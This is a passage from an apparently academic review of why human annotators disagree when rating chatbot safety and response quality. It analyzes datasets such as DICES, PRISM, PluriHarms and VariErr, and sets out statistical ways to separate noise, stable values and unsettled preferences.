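Differences between groups of people are hard to dismiss as carelessness, because random mistakes should affect all groups about equally. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the data in *DICES Dataset* to detect such differences. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the more controlled part, 123 US raters of different ages and races judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. In the other part, 173 raters from the US and India each judged some of 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

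In the smaller set, just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of the 16 questions, so one careless click could change it. A safety expert disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations, nearly always because the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

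Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analyzed both parts together in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. In their opening example, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Black raters were more likely to call this unsafe (70%) than White raters (36%). Given the history of racist violence in the US, this gap is unlikely to be noise.

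Across all conversations, the odds of a less safe rating were about 3.1 times as high for South Asian raters as for White raters, and about half as high for East Asian raters as for White raters. Younger raters were more likely than older ones to call a conversation unsafe. The effect of gender differed by ethnicity. Women reported more risks than men among South Asian and White raters, but fewer among East Asian raters. Indigenous raters, of whom there were only ten, reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, an increase of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for White raters.

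*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of people, with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries who chose their own topics. Each participant first answered a survey about their background and what they want from an AI system, then held up to six conversations, some about their values or something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes a good response, so that the ratings would reflect the participants' own standards.

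In the survey, most people agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided over whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Preferences among models also differed by region. One model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and another seven places lower among Asian participants. But rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance.

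When US participants saw the most popular model alongside three random others, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model will satisfy everyone. That may well be true, but inconsistent ratings could produce the same figure. The values participants stated in the survey also correlated only weakly with how they later judged the responses. The choice of annotators still mattered. When the researchers simulated letting 100 White Americans choose the model instead of a representative group of 100, average satisfaction across the whole population appeared to rise, but non-White participants were worse off.

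### How well demographic traits predict labels

A difference between groups may be a poor guide to how any individual will judge. Nine of the 25 White raters and 16 of the 23 Black raters called the lynching conversation unsafe. Someone who guessed "unsafe" for all 48 would be right about 25 of them, or 52%. Someone who guessed "unsafe" only for the Black raters would be right about 32, or 67%. This example was chosen for its large gap, and guessing by race is still wrong for a third of the raters.

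In Homan and colleagues' analysis, raters of the same race, gender, age and education differed almost as much as raters overall. The estimated spread between individual raters fell only from 2.33 to 2.25 after accounting for these traits, even when the traits could interact. This is the main objection to explaining disagreement by values that belong to groups.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the objection on 147,297 labels from 2,614 US annotators. The labels came from five datasets, including DICES, and covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The researchers trained a language model to predict how a particular annotator would label a particular text. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

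When the model had been trained on other labels from the same annotators, demographic traits improved its predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new to the model, traits barely helped in any of the five tasks. Orlikowski and colleagues explain this by noting that the traits helped mostly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, and gave no consistent gain for common combinations. The model had apparently used unusual combinations to identify individual annotators, and had learned very little about how older people or women rate texts.

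An earlier study, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), also found that traits add nothing once a model is given the annotator's identity. Its title refers to the mistake of inferring something about an individual from a group average. But in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), demographic traits reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 10%, and adding ID numbers to the traits made the predictions worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences between datasets may explain the conflict. They also used only four traits, so others, such as religion or politics, might have predicted more.

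A pluralist can reply that values need not follow demographic lines. Two women of the same age, race and education can disagree about swearing or about when a chatbot should refuse. Annotators' answers to more direct questions about their values may therefore predict their labels better than demographic traits do. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, combining demographic traits with annotators' survey answers reduced prediction error by 22%, more than twice as much as using traits alone. The federal judges' views about punishment similarly helped predict the length of the sentences they gave.

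The ID result supports this reply because it shows that annotators differ in ways that carry over to new texts. If the differences were only momentary slips, knowing who the annotator was would not have helped the model. The ID also brought the model's predicted spread of ratings closer to the actual spread on contested texts. This matters for the noise reading because a model can learn a good part of what separates annotators without any information about their backgrounds.

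But some of what the model learned from the ID may not reflect values. All five tasks asked for ratings of single texts, so the model may have partly learned how strict each annotator was, and partly their mood if they labeled many texts in one sitting. It may also have learned consistent errors, since an annotator who always misses sarcasm, and so rates sarcastic emails as polite, is as predictable as one who objects to swearing.

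## The case that there is no settled answer to find

On the noise reading, a label reflects a shared standard, and on the pluralist reading, it reflects the annotator's own preference. On the underdetermination reading, the labels for some pairs reflect neither. "Underdetermination" can refer to at least four conditions, and better instructions would fix only some of them.

### What can be missing

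An instruction may leave the criterion open, as "helpful" does in the promotion example. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 graduate students to judge the "quality" of responses and left the word undefined because they wanted personal interpretations. A developer can settle the criterion with better instructions. If the developer writes that practical advice comes first, Response A wins. But the developer has then supplied the answer, and the labels no longer show what the annotators would have preferred.

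The annotator may also have no view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had switched sides. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have resembled those from 1958 more than those from 1956. But on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. Answers from people who hold no view on the question became known as non-attitudes.

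Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could make the answers of people with real opinions look as unstable as those of people with none. If so, many apparent non-attitudes would be measurement error. Instructions can't give an annotator a view where none exists, but they can provide a rule to follow or let the annotator abstain.

People may also form a preference while answering. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Apparently, naming a price made them think more about the size of the prize. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued more generally that people often build a preference from whatever considerations come to mind, and that different ways of asking bring different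 considerations to mind.

Something similar may happen with preference labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators rated responses one at a time and also compared the same responses in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Their choices matched their own ratings in 60% of pairs. In 28%, they had a preference in one task but not the other, and in 12% they preferred opposite responses. Two different annotators comparing the same pair gave the same answer 59% of the time, so people were hardly more consistent with themselves across the two tasks than with someone else on one task. The difference is clearer on a kappa that counts a reversal as worse than a switch to "no preference", which was 0.50 for the same person across tasks and 0.40 for different people. Some of the inconsistency is probably occasion noise, since the tasks took place at different times.

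Better instructions only partly solve the problem of constructed preferences. They can direct all annotators to the same considerations, which should make the labels more stable, but different instructions might have produced equally stable labels in favor of the other response.

Finally, the responses themselves may be impossible to rank. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose an annotator thinks carefully about the promotion and can't rank the plan above or below the sympathetic response. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Now suppose we add a useful tip to the plan, and the annotator agrees that this improves it but still can't rank it above the sympathetic response. Then the two responses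 were not equally good to begin with.

Ruth Chang accepts this argument but thinks that such options can still be compared. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter. If we imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo, it would be strange if one small step made comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A defender of the noise reading can reply that one of the two responses is slightly better and the annotator can't tell which.

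Reward models can't represent incomparability or parity, because they give each response a single score. Suppose annotators split evenly between a plan and a sympathetic response, and 90% prefer an improved version of the plan to the original. In the standard formula, the improved plan then scores 2.2 points more than either of the other two, so the formula predicts that 90% will also prefer it to the sympathetic response. If that vote is still close to even, single scores don't fit the votes. But two groups with firm and opposite tastes would produce the same result, so testing for incomparability or parity requires repeated choices from one person.

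Instructions to annotators can't make incomparable responses comparable. A tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the shorter response, could make annotators agree perfectly without making the shorter response better.

### Whether someone has to be wrong

Annotators may also have firm views on a question that has no single answer for everyone. Philosophers call it faultless disagreement when one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither is mistaken. The usual examples are matters of taste.

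In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume argued that a standard can settle some disagreements about taste but not all. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. One detects leather and the other iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume thought that art also has qualities that some people perceive better than others, and that the joint verdict of practiced and unprejudiced critics sets the standard. But he saw no way to decide between a young man who prefers Ovid and an older one who prefers Horace or Tacitus, and he considered neither man at fault.

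One argument against the possibility of faultless disagreement is that if one annotator says A is better and another says it isn't, one of them has said something false and is therefore at fault. One reply is that both are describing their own tastes, as in "I like A more". Then neither is wrong, but they no longer disagree. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), instead treats truth as relative. "A is better" can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's, and people make no mistake when they believe what is true from their own.

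In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane argues that the truth of a taste claim depends on the tastes of whoever is currently assessing it. This helps explain why people take back old judgments. Someone who called fish fingers delicious as a child, and now dislikes them, may say "I was wrong" rather than "that was true then".

These theories treat a changed label differently. If labels describe the annotator's taste at the time, both the old and new labels can be correct. On MacFarlane's view, the annotator should withdraw the old one. A follower of Hume would ask when the annotator judged more carefully. But in all three theories the annotator has a view, so faultless disagreement supports the pluralist reading more than the claim that there was no preference to record.

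### Spread and muddle

One person's wishes can be unsettled in at least two ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called them spread and muddle in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Spread means that what someone would want is unpredictable. For example, they might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things like their blood sugar. Muddle means that what they would want is contradictory, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.

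Developers can measure spread by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers, but the average can hide contradictory preferences. Suppose the user who lost the promotion would want sympathy after getting a plan, and a plan after getting sympathy. If half of this user's complaints ask for sympathy and half ask for a plan, the average is 50%, the same as for a user who would be happy with either.

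Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where many people's wishes strongly agree and have little spread or muddle. He treated disagreement between people as separate from both, so a population could be deeply divided even if everyone in it knew exactly what they wanted. He was also describing wishes after a lot of reflection, and muddle in a quick label might disappear if the annotator thought for longer.

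### When one person rates the same thing differently

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unsettled preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated responses in their own conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted an inconsistency when one person's ratings of two similar items differed by at least 15 points.

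In PRISM, 136 pairs (19.9%) showed inconsistencies, involving 103 annotators (26.6%), with an average gap of 34 points. In PluriHarms, all 14 pairs and 91% of annotators showed inconsistencies, with an average gap of 42 points.

These rates overstate the instability. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained identical responses. In the others, the annotator may have liked one response better, which is what PRISM was supposed to record. The 103 annotators are about 7% of PRISM's 1,500 participants, so the 26.6% presumably leaves out people who had no similar pair. In PluriHarms, the prompts in a pair were never identical, and some differed in ways that should affect the rating. For example, both prompts in one pair asked how to gain the trust of children online, but one concerned children under 12 and the other teenagers.

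The researchers then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same, and sorted them into four categories:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases, or 57%):** one person wrote "Hello" and rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases):** a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because neutrality can seem either balanced or evasive.
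- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases):** one person gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt. The researchers suspect that the person didn't read it the first time.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case):** one person gave 63 and 85 to a response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

The categories closely follow the type of content:

| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
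|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers had selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. If these 44 cases came from 1,000 repeated ratings, the 25 non-attitudes would be 2.5% of the ratings. Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, found that scores for identical responses were closer together when they came from one person than when they came from different people. They attributed some of the remaining variation to the sliders that participants used.

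According to Kirk and colleagues, these duplicates arise when one message gets two or more identical responses. If the three greetings appeared together, the ratings of 10, 50 and 100 don't show that the rater changed their mind. Perhaps the rater saw three sliders and felt the scores ought to differ.

Ghafouri and colleagues also assigned the categories themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so the neat pattern in the first row of the table partly results from how they assigned the categories. Some of the non-attitudes also look like ordinary errors. One person gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache (a container that people hide for others to find). On the noise reading, the 15 is a mistake, because the question has a correct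 answer and the response gave it.

### Sensitivity to wording

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked at pairs with similar content. In one pair, both prompts asked for help running a nuclear reactor dangerously. The first involved overriding the boron controls, which regulate the reaction, and ignoring the alarms. The second involved increasing power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. One person rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

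The researchers judged three pairs of prompts, including this one, to be equivalent. In 16.7% of comparisons within these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 24.2% for the reactor prompts and 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but in 7.9% of comparisons the person rated the other prompt as worse by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large gaps on equivalent prompts as constructed preferences and the reversals as non-attitudes, though they acknowledge that some raters may have unusual values.

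The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Someone who ignores an alarm may still have a working automatic shutdown, while "maximize reactor power output" can sound like ordinary engineering. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Li and colleagues also had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same one. If the reactor prompts came from the same starting prompt, the model had been told to make one more harmful than the other. Raters did score them differently on average, at 80 and 65, but that 15-point difference can hardly explain a gap of 100 points. The dataset also excludes people who failed attention checks, which makes carelessness less likely.

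### Which harm verdicts flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This would matter a great deal for safety training, but the figure needs some explanation.

The data had no repeated prompts, so they couldn't filter by self-agreement. Instead, they measured how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They interpreted a ratio near 1 as a sign that the person had weak or no preferences on the theme. Most annotators' average ratios were below 1, so their ratings were not random.

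The researchers then simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and checking whether most of them rated it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed on 11 prompts. Adding the two gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure of 18.6% comes from. If so, removing inconsistent annotators reverses only about 11% of verdicts.

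The ratio can also penalize good judgment. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe prompts, so a sensible rater might score five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity. If their other ratings are spread just as widely, their ratio is about 1. Someone who gives 100 to anything that sounds at all dangerous shows no variation within the theme. As long as they give low scores to a few harmless prompts, their ratings still vary overall, so their ratio is close to 0.

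Annotators who give the top harm rating to nearly everything dangerous are therefore consistent by construction. This could explain much of the paper's finding that inconsistent annotators are more permissive (a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating). It could also explain why filtering changes verdicts, since filtering would leave a stricter group.

Li and colleagues instead attribute much of the disagreement in the same ratings to annotators' values and backgrounds. However, traits such as education, politics and empathy, together with their interactions, explained only 6.9% of the variance in the ratings.

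### Accepting more than one response

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians prompts based on local online debates about topics like language, religion and work. Each prompt came with three responses. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not, instead of having to choose one, and gave a short reason. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the responses were acceptable to a majority, so training only on the most popular response would discard others that a majority also accepted.

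Chua and colleagues interpret this as pluralism. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. But pluralism concerns differences between people, and in 225 of the 321 cases in which a participant judged a prompt, that one person accepted several responses.

That result also fits the view that forced choices hide ties. Suppose three people consider two responses equally good but must each choose one. If they choose at random, their labels will split two to one 75% of the time, even though they all hold the same opinion. In the Malaysian data, two or more responses tied for the most votes on 44 of the 107 prompts.

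Still, a participant who accepted two responses may have strongly preferred one of them. Participants didn't say which acceptable response they liked best, so the study can't show how many would have been indifferent in a forced choice.

The 79% also depends heavily on how lenient the participants were. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. Their written reasons suggest that they weren't choosing at random, but the 79% isn't evidence of that.

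The design may also have encouraged leniency, since the instructions told participants that there was no single correct answer. The researchers had wanted one of the three responses to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but on sensitive topics the models often gave similarly cautious answers. In those cases, participants may have accepted several responses because there was little difference between them.

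### Hesitation before choosing

Annotators may hesitate when they have to choose between responses they can't rank. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how people read before they choose by blurring the text and having annotators reveal it with the mouse. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25. Annotators who disagreed with each other went back and forth between the two responses more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed.

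People with firm but opposite tastes would have less reason to hesitate, so this is some evidence that unsettled judgments contribute to disagreement. But annotators might also hesitate over a small difference in quality, as the noise explanation predicts. The reading data can't distinguish between these two causes of hesitation.

Re-reading is not always a sign of indecision. Annotators who agreed were more likely to return to any part of the text, and those who re-read usually looked last at the response they went on to choose, so they may have been checking their decision. Re-reading was also no more common when the two responses had similar meanings, although such responses can still differ in quality.

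Annotators also tended to skip the ends of responses. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. Some skipping is normal, since readers spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the". But if a response made its best point in the last paragraph, some annotators may have rejected it without reading that point.

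## Whether the labels alone can show why people disagree

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that collecting more labels can't show why annotators disagree when the labels are anonymous forced choices. Even an unlimited number of these labels would fit several different explanations of a close vote.

For a given pair of responses, their model gives each annotator three probabilities: of preferring A, of preferring B, and of preferring neither. "Neither" covers ties, indecision, incomparability and refusals to choose. Subtracting the chance of preferring B from the chance of preferring A gives the annotator's lean, which runs from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A). Three numbers then describe the population:

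- **Average preference (μ)** is the mean lean.
- **Persistent disagreement (τ)** is the variance of the lean across annotators. It is zero if everyone has the same lean, even if they all keep changing their answers.
- **Non-binary share (α)** is how often annotators prefer neither response.

In the model, annotators with no preference flip a fair coin when the task forces a choice, so the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so counting votes can only put outer limits on their values.

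### One vote, three populations

An even split, with μ = 0, could come from any of these populations:

| Population | τ | α | Votes for A | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two equal camps never change their answers | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Annotators in the wavering population have a preference each time they are asked, but it is equally likely to be for either response, as the noise reading predicts when two responses are of equal quality. The camps fit the pluralist reading, and the indifferent population fits the underdetermination reading. All three populations produce the same votes, though a developer would want to train differently in each case.

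Uneven votes are ambiguous too, within exact limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For the six-to-four vote over the promotion, μ is 0.2 if we treat the vote as an exact measure of the population. As many as 80% of annotators could have no preference. Half of them would choose A by chance, and the other 20% of annotators would all prefer A, which gives 60% for A. At the other extreme, 60% of annotators could always choose A and 40% always choose B, which makes τ 0.96. The range is much narrower when the vote is lopsided. If 95% choose A, at most 10% can have no preference.

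Saravanan and colleagues also show that if two populations produce the same votes, any statistical test that uses only the votes to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. This is true however many votes the test uses.

Forced choices can misrepresent even the average preference if annotators who have no preference don't choose at random. Suppose 20% of annotators have no preference and always pick the response on the left, while the rest are evenly divided. If response A is on the left, it gets 60% of the votes, although annotators don't prefer it on average. Randomizing the order would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help if the undecided annotators always picked the longer response.

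### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Two changes to the task provide the missing information. Asking the same people about the same pair again identifies τ, because only the two camps in the table repeat their answers reliably. Adding a "no preference" option identifies α, because only the indifferent annotators would use it.

The developer can estimate all three numbers by making both changes, but not by making only one. Repeated forced choices can't distinguish wavering from indifference, since both give 50% self-agreement. A "no preference" option, used once, can't distinguish wavering from fixed camps, since neither group would choose it. Only some of the annotators need to do the extra work, as long as they resemble the rest.

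A single "no preference" option still combines ties with pairs that people can't compare. Separate options would distinguish the two if annotators understand the difference. Offering the option on both occasions would show whether the same people keep choosing it. Those who do may have no view on the question, while the indecision of those who don't may be temporary. All of this assumes that annotators choose "no preference" only when they have none, but a tired annotator might choose it to avoid reading two long responses.

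### Calculating the persistent share

The effect of asking twice reduces to a simple comparison between two kinds of disagreement. Let p be the chance that a particular annotator picks A in a forced choice. That annotator's two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Labels from two randomly chosen annotators differ with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the average of p across annotators. If we average the first expression over all annotators and subtract it from the second, what remains is twice the variance of p. The lean equals 2p − 1, so its variance, τ, is four times the variance of p. Therefore:

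disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ/2

If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the total variance of the labels on a pair is twice the disagreement between people. Dividing τ by this total gives the share of the variance that is persistent:

persistent share = 1 − (disagreement with oneself / disagreement between people)

Suppose two annotators agree 70% of the time, so they disagree 30% of the time and the total variance is 0.6. If self-agreement is 80%, it exceeds agreement between annotators by 10 percentage points, so τ is 0.2 and one third of the variance is persistent. If self-agreement is 95%, the gap is 25 points, τ is 0.5, and five sixths of the variance is persistent. The same 70% agreement can therefore occur when disagreement is mostly passing or mostly persistent.

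The formula gives the size of the persistent component but not how it is spread among people. Suppose annotators split evenly on a pair of responses and one third of the variance is persistent. A third of the annotators might have fixed views, half of them for each response, while the rest choose at random. Or every annotator might have a favorite, with half favoring each response, and pick it 79% of the time. In both populations, annotators who label the pair twice would agree with themselves 67% of the time on average. Personalization could serve the third with fixed views very well in the first population and everyone moderately well in the second.

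Estimating τ to within about 0.1 for this single, evenly split pair would also require roughly 340 people who each label the pair twice, based on the variances that Saravanan and colleagues derive. A developer would more likely pool many pairs, since the formula also holds for averages. But an average of one third could come from a few pairs on which annotators consistently disagree and many with no stable disagreement.

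### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a person's two labels are related only through the same underlying lean. This assumption fails when annotators remember their first label. Suppose they would repeat 80% of their choices without remembering them, but on half of the pairs they recall their first answer and copy it. Self-agreement rises to 90%. With 70% agreement between people, the calculated persistent share rises from one third to two thirds.

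A bad mood has a similar effect if both labels come from the same sitting. Waiting longer between labels reduces these problems, but it also gives people time to change their minds. That lowers self-agreement and makes a view someone sincerely held at the time look like noise.

Habits and mistakes can also persist. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will agree with themselves perfectly unless the developer swaps the responses' positions the second time. Repeated misreadings also count towards τ, as do stable differences in interpretation, which Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge. A high persistent share therefore shows that people differ reliably, but not that their differences are legitimate.

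Nor does a low share show that annotators are making errors, since people with muddled wishes would contradict themselves without misreading anything.

The paper's experiments use only simulated annotators that fit its assumptions. In one experiment, 143 populations all split about 70/30, although τ ranged from 0 to 0.84 and α from 0 to 60%. This confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about how real people label.

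The impossibility result also applies only when labels are anonymous. A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can look for patterns across different pairs. Orlikowski and colleagues did this when they used annotators' ID numbers to predict those annotators' ratings of new texts. These patterns can reveal a general tendency, such as strictness, without repeated items. But to infer someone's stable view of one particular pair this way, the developer must assume that it resembles their view of others.

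### When annotators judge their own labels

Researchers can also ask annotators whether they still stand by a label. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues collected the labels and later reviews that Chew and colleagues analyzed. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labeled whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and they could give more than one label. They also wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, and in the review they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

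In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", because the first sentence gives only a minimum price. A third answered "contradicts", reasoning that the first sentence says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The fourth answered "follows". The annotators who answered "contradicts" and "follows" both rejected their own explanations when they reviewed the item.

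In this dataset, a label is an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their explanation for it. "Contradicts" is therefore an error, although two of the three other annotators said its explanation made sense. If their votes had decided the matter, the label would have counted as a valid alternative. Letting annotators identify errors avoids imposing an outside standard, but the result still depends on which annotators decide.

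Authors accepted 88.6% of their own explanations. At least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8%. Removing rejected explanations made the remaining labels more consistent:

| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their authors still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

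Some of the original disagreement was therefore error by the annotators' own standards, and 37.6% of items had at least one such error. But much of the disagreement remained after annotators withdrew the labels they no longer accepted. The further rise in agreement to 0.69 is less informative, because removing labels that others reject tends to raise agreement whether or not those labels are wrong. The items also came from a collection of sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so both error and variation are probably more common than in ordinary data.

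The 88.6% can't go into the formula above because it doesn't measure self-agreement. Annotators were approving an explanation, not choosing a label again, and someone can accept an argument for an answer they wouldn't give. They also saw everyone else's explanations while they judged their own. Some may have noticed a slip or changed their minds after reading a better argument. Some may also have remembered what they wrote.

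Indecision probably explains only part of the disagreement in natural language inference. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels but chose just one in 83% of responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than from each person's uncertainty. However, choosing a label once doesn't show that the person would choose it again. In VariErr, annotators answered "I don't know" 331 times, and the researchers left those answers out of the second round.

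### One shared truth or several

Chew and colleagues fit two models to these labels. The shared-truth model treats the label whose explanations received the most approvals as the correct one for each item, and counts any other label as an error. The individual-truth model counts a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected the explanation. Both models estimate how much the odds of an error vary between items and between annotators.

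The results depend heavily on the definition of error. Under a shared truth, errors varied much more between items (a variance of 0.55) than between annotators (0.09). Under individual truths, they hardly varied between items (0.00) but varied a lot between annotators (1.41). This difference is partly built into the definitions. When four people split over an item, some of them must be wrong under a shared truth, so errors cluster on contested items. Neither model can show which definition is right.

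The shared-truth model also gives a small variance of 0.05 between "trials", which Chew and colleagues interpret as variation within a person. But nobody labeled the items twice, so the 0.05 doesn't measure occasion noise. The two trials are two ways of scoring the same label. The first is based on whether the label matches the consensus. The second also considers whether the person who gave the label still accepted the explanation for it, and counts a label that departs from the consensus as correct if that person later rejected the explanation.

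Chew and colleagues propose a diagnostic for choosing between the two models, based on who approves whose explanations. It estimates how much approval varies with the item, the writer of the explanation, the person judging it, and the pairing of writer and judge. If there is one shared truth, some items should be hard for everyone and the other three sources of variation should matter little. If people have individual truths, writers should differ, and certain pairs of people should consistently accept each other's reasoning.

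A typical explanation had about a 90% chance of approval. For each variance, the last two columns below show the approval rates for cases one standard deviation below and above the typical one.

| Source | Variance | Approval if one deviation lower | Approval if one deviation higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% | 97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% | 96% |
| Author–judge combination | 0.23 | 86% | 94% |
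| Author | 0.02 | 89% | 92% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the numbers only partly support this. In the clearest individual-truth pattern they describe, authors and author–judge combinations would account for far more variation than items. In this task, they are the two smallest sources of variation, and items account for about four times as much as the combinations.

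The largest source of variation is the judge. Some people approve more explanations than others, though strict and lenient judges may agree about which explanations are better. This difference in strictness also casts doubt on the large differences in the individual-truth model. Other people's approval hardly depended on whose explanation they were reading, so the four annotators seem to have done about equally good work. Any who rejected many more of their own explanations were probably stricter judges, not more careless labelers.

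Author–judge combinations are the best evidence for shared ways of thinking, but in four of the 16 combinations people are judging their own explanations. A general tendency to favor one's own explanations would therefore look like a special understanding between author and judge. The diagnostic also has no term for how a particular judge reacts to a particular item, which is the effect that the noise and pluralist readings interpret differently. Adding one might be possible because each judge saw about four explanations per item, but a judge's approval of several explanations in one sitting would not show that the reaction lasts.

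### Recognizing the same annotator again

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, also looked for stable differences between the same four people by testing whether a classifier could identify who had written a label and its explanation. They trained it on 250 of the items and tested it on the other 250, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing what each person had written about a given item.

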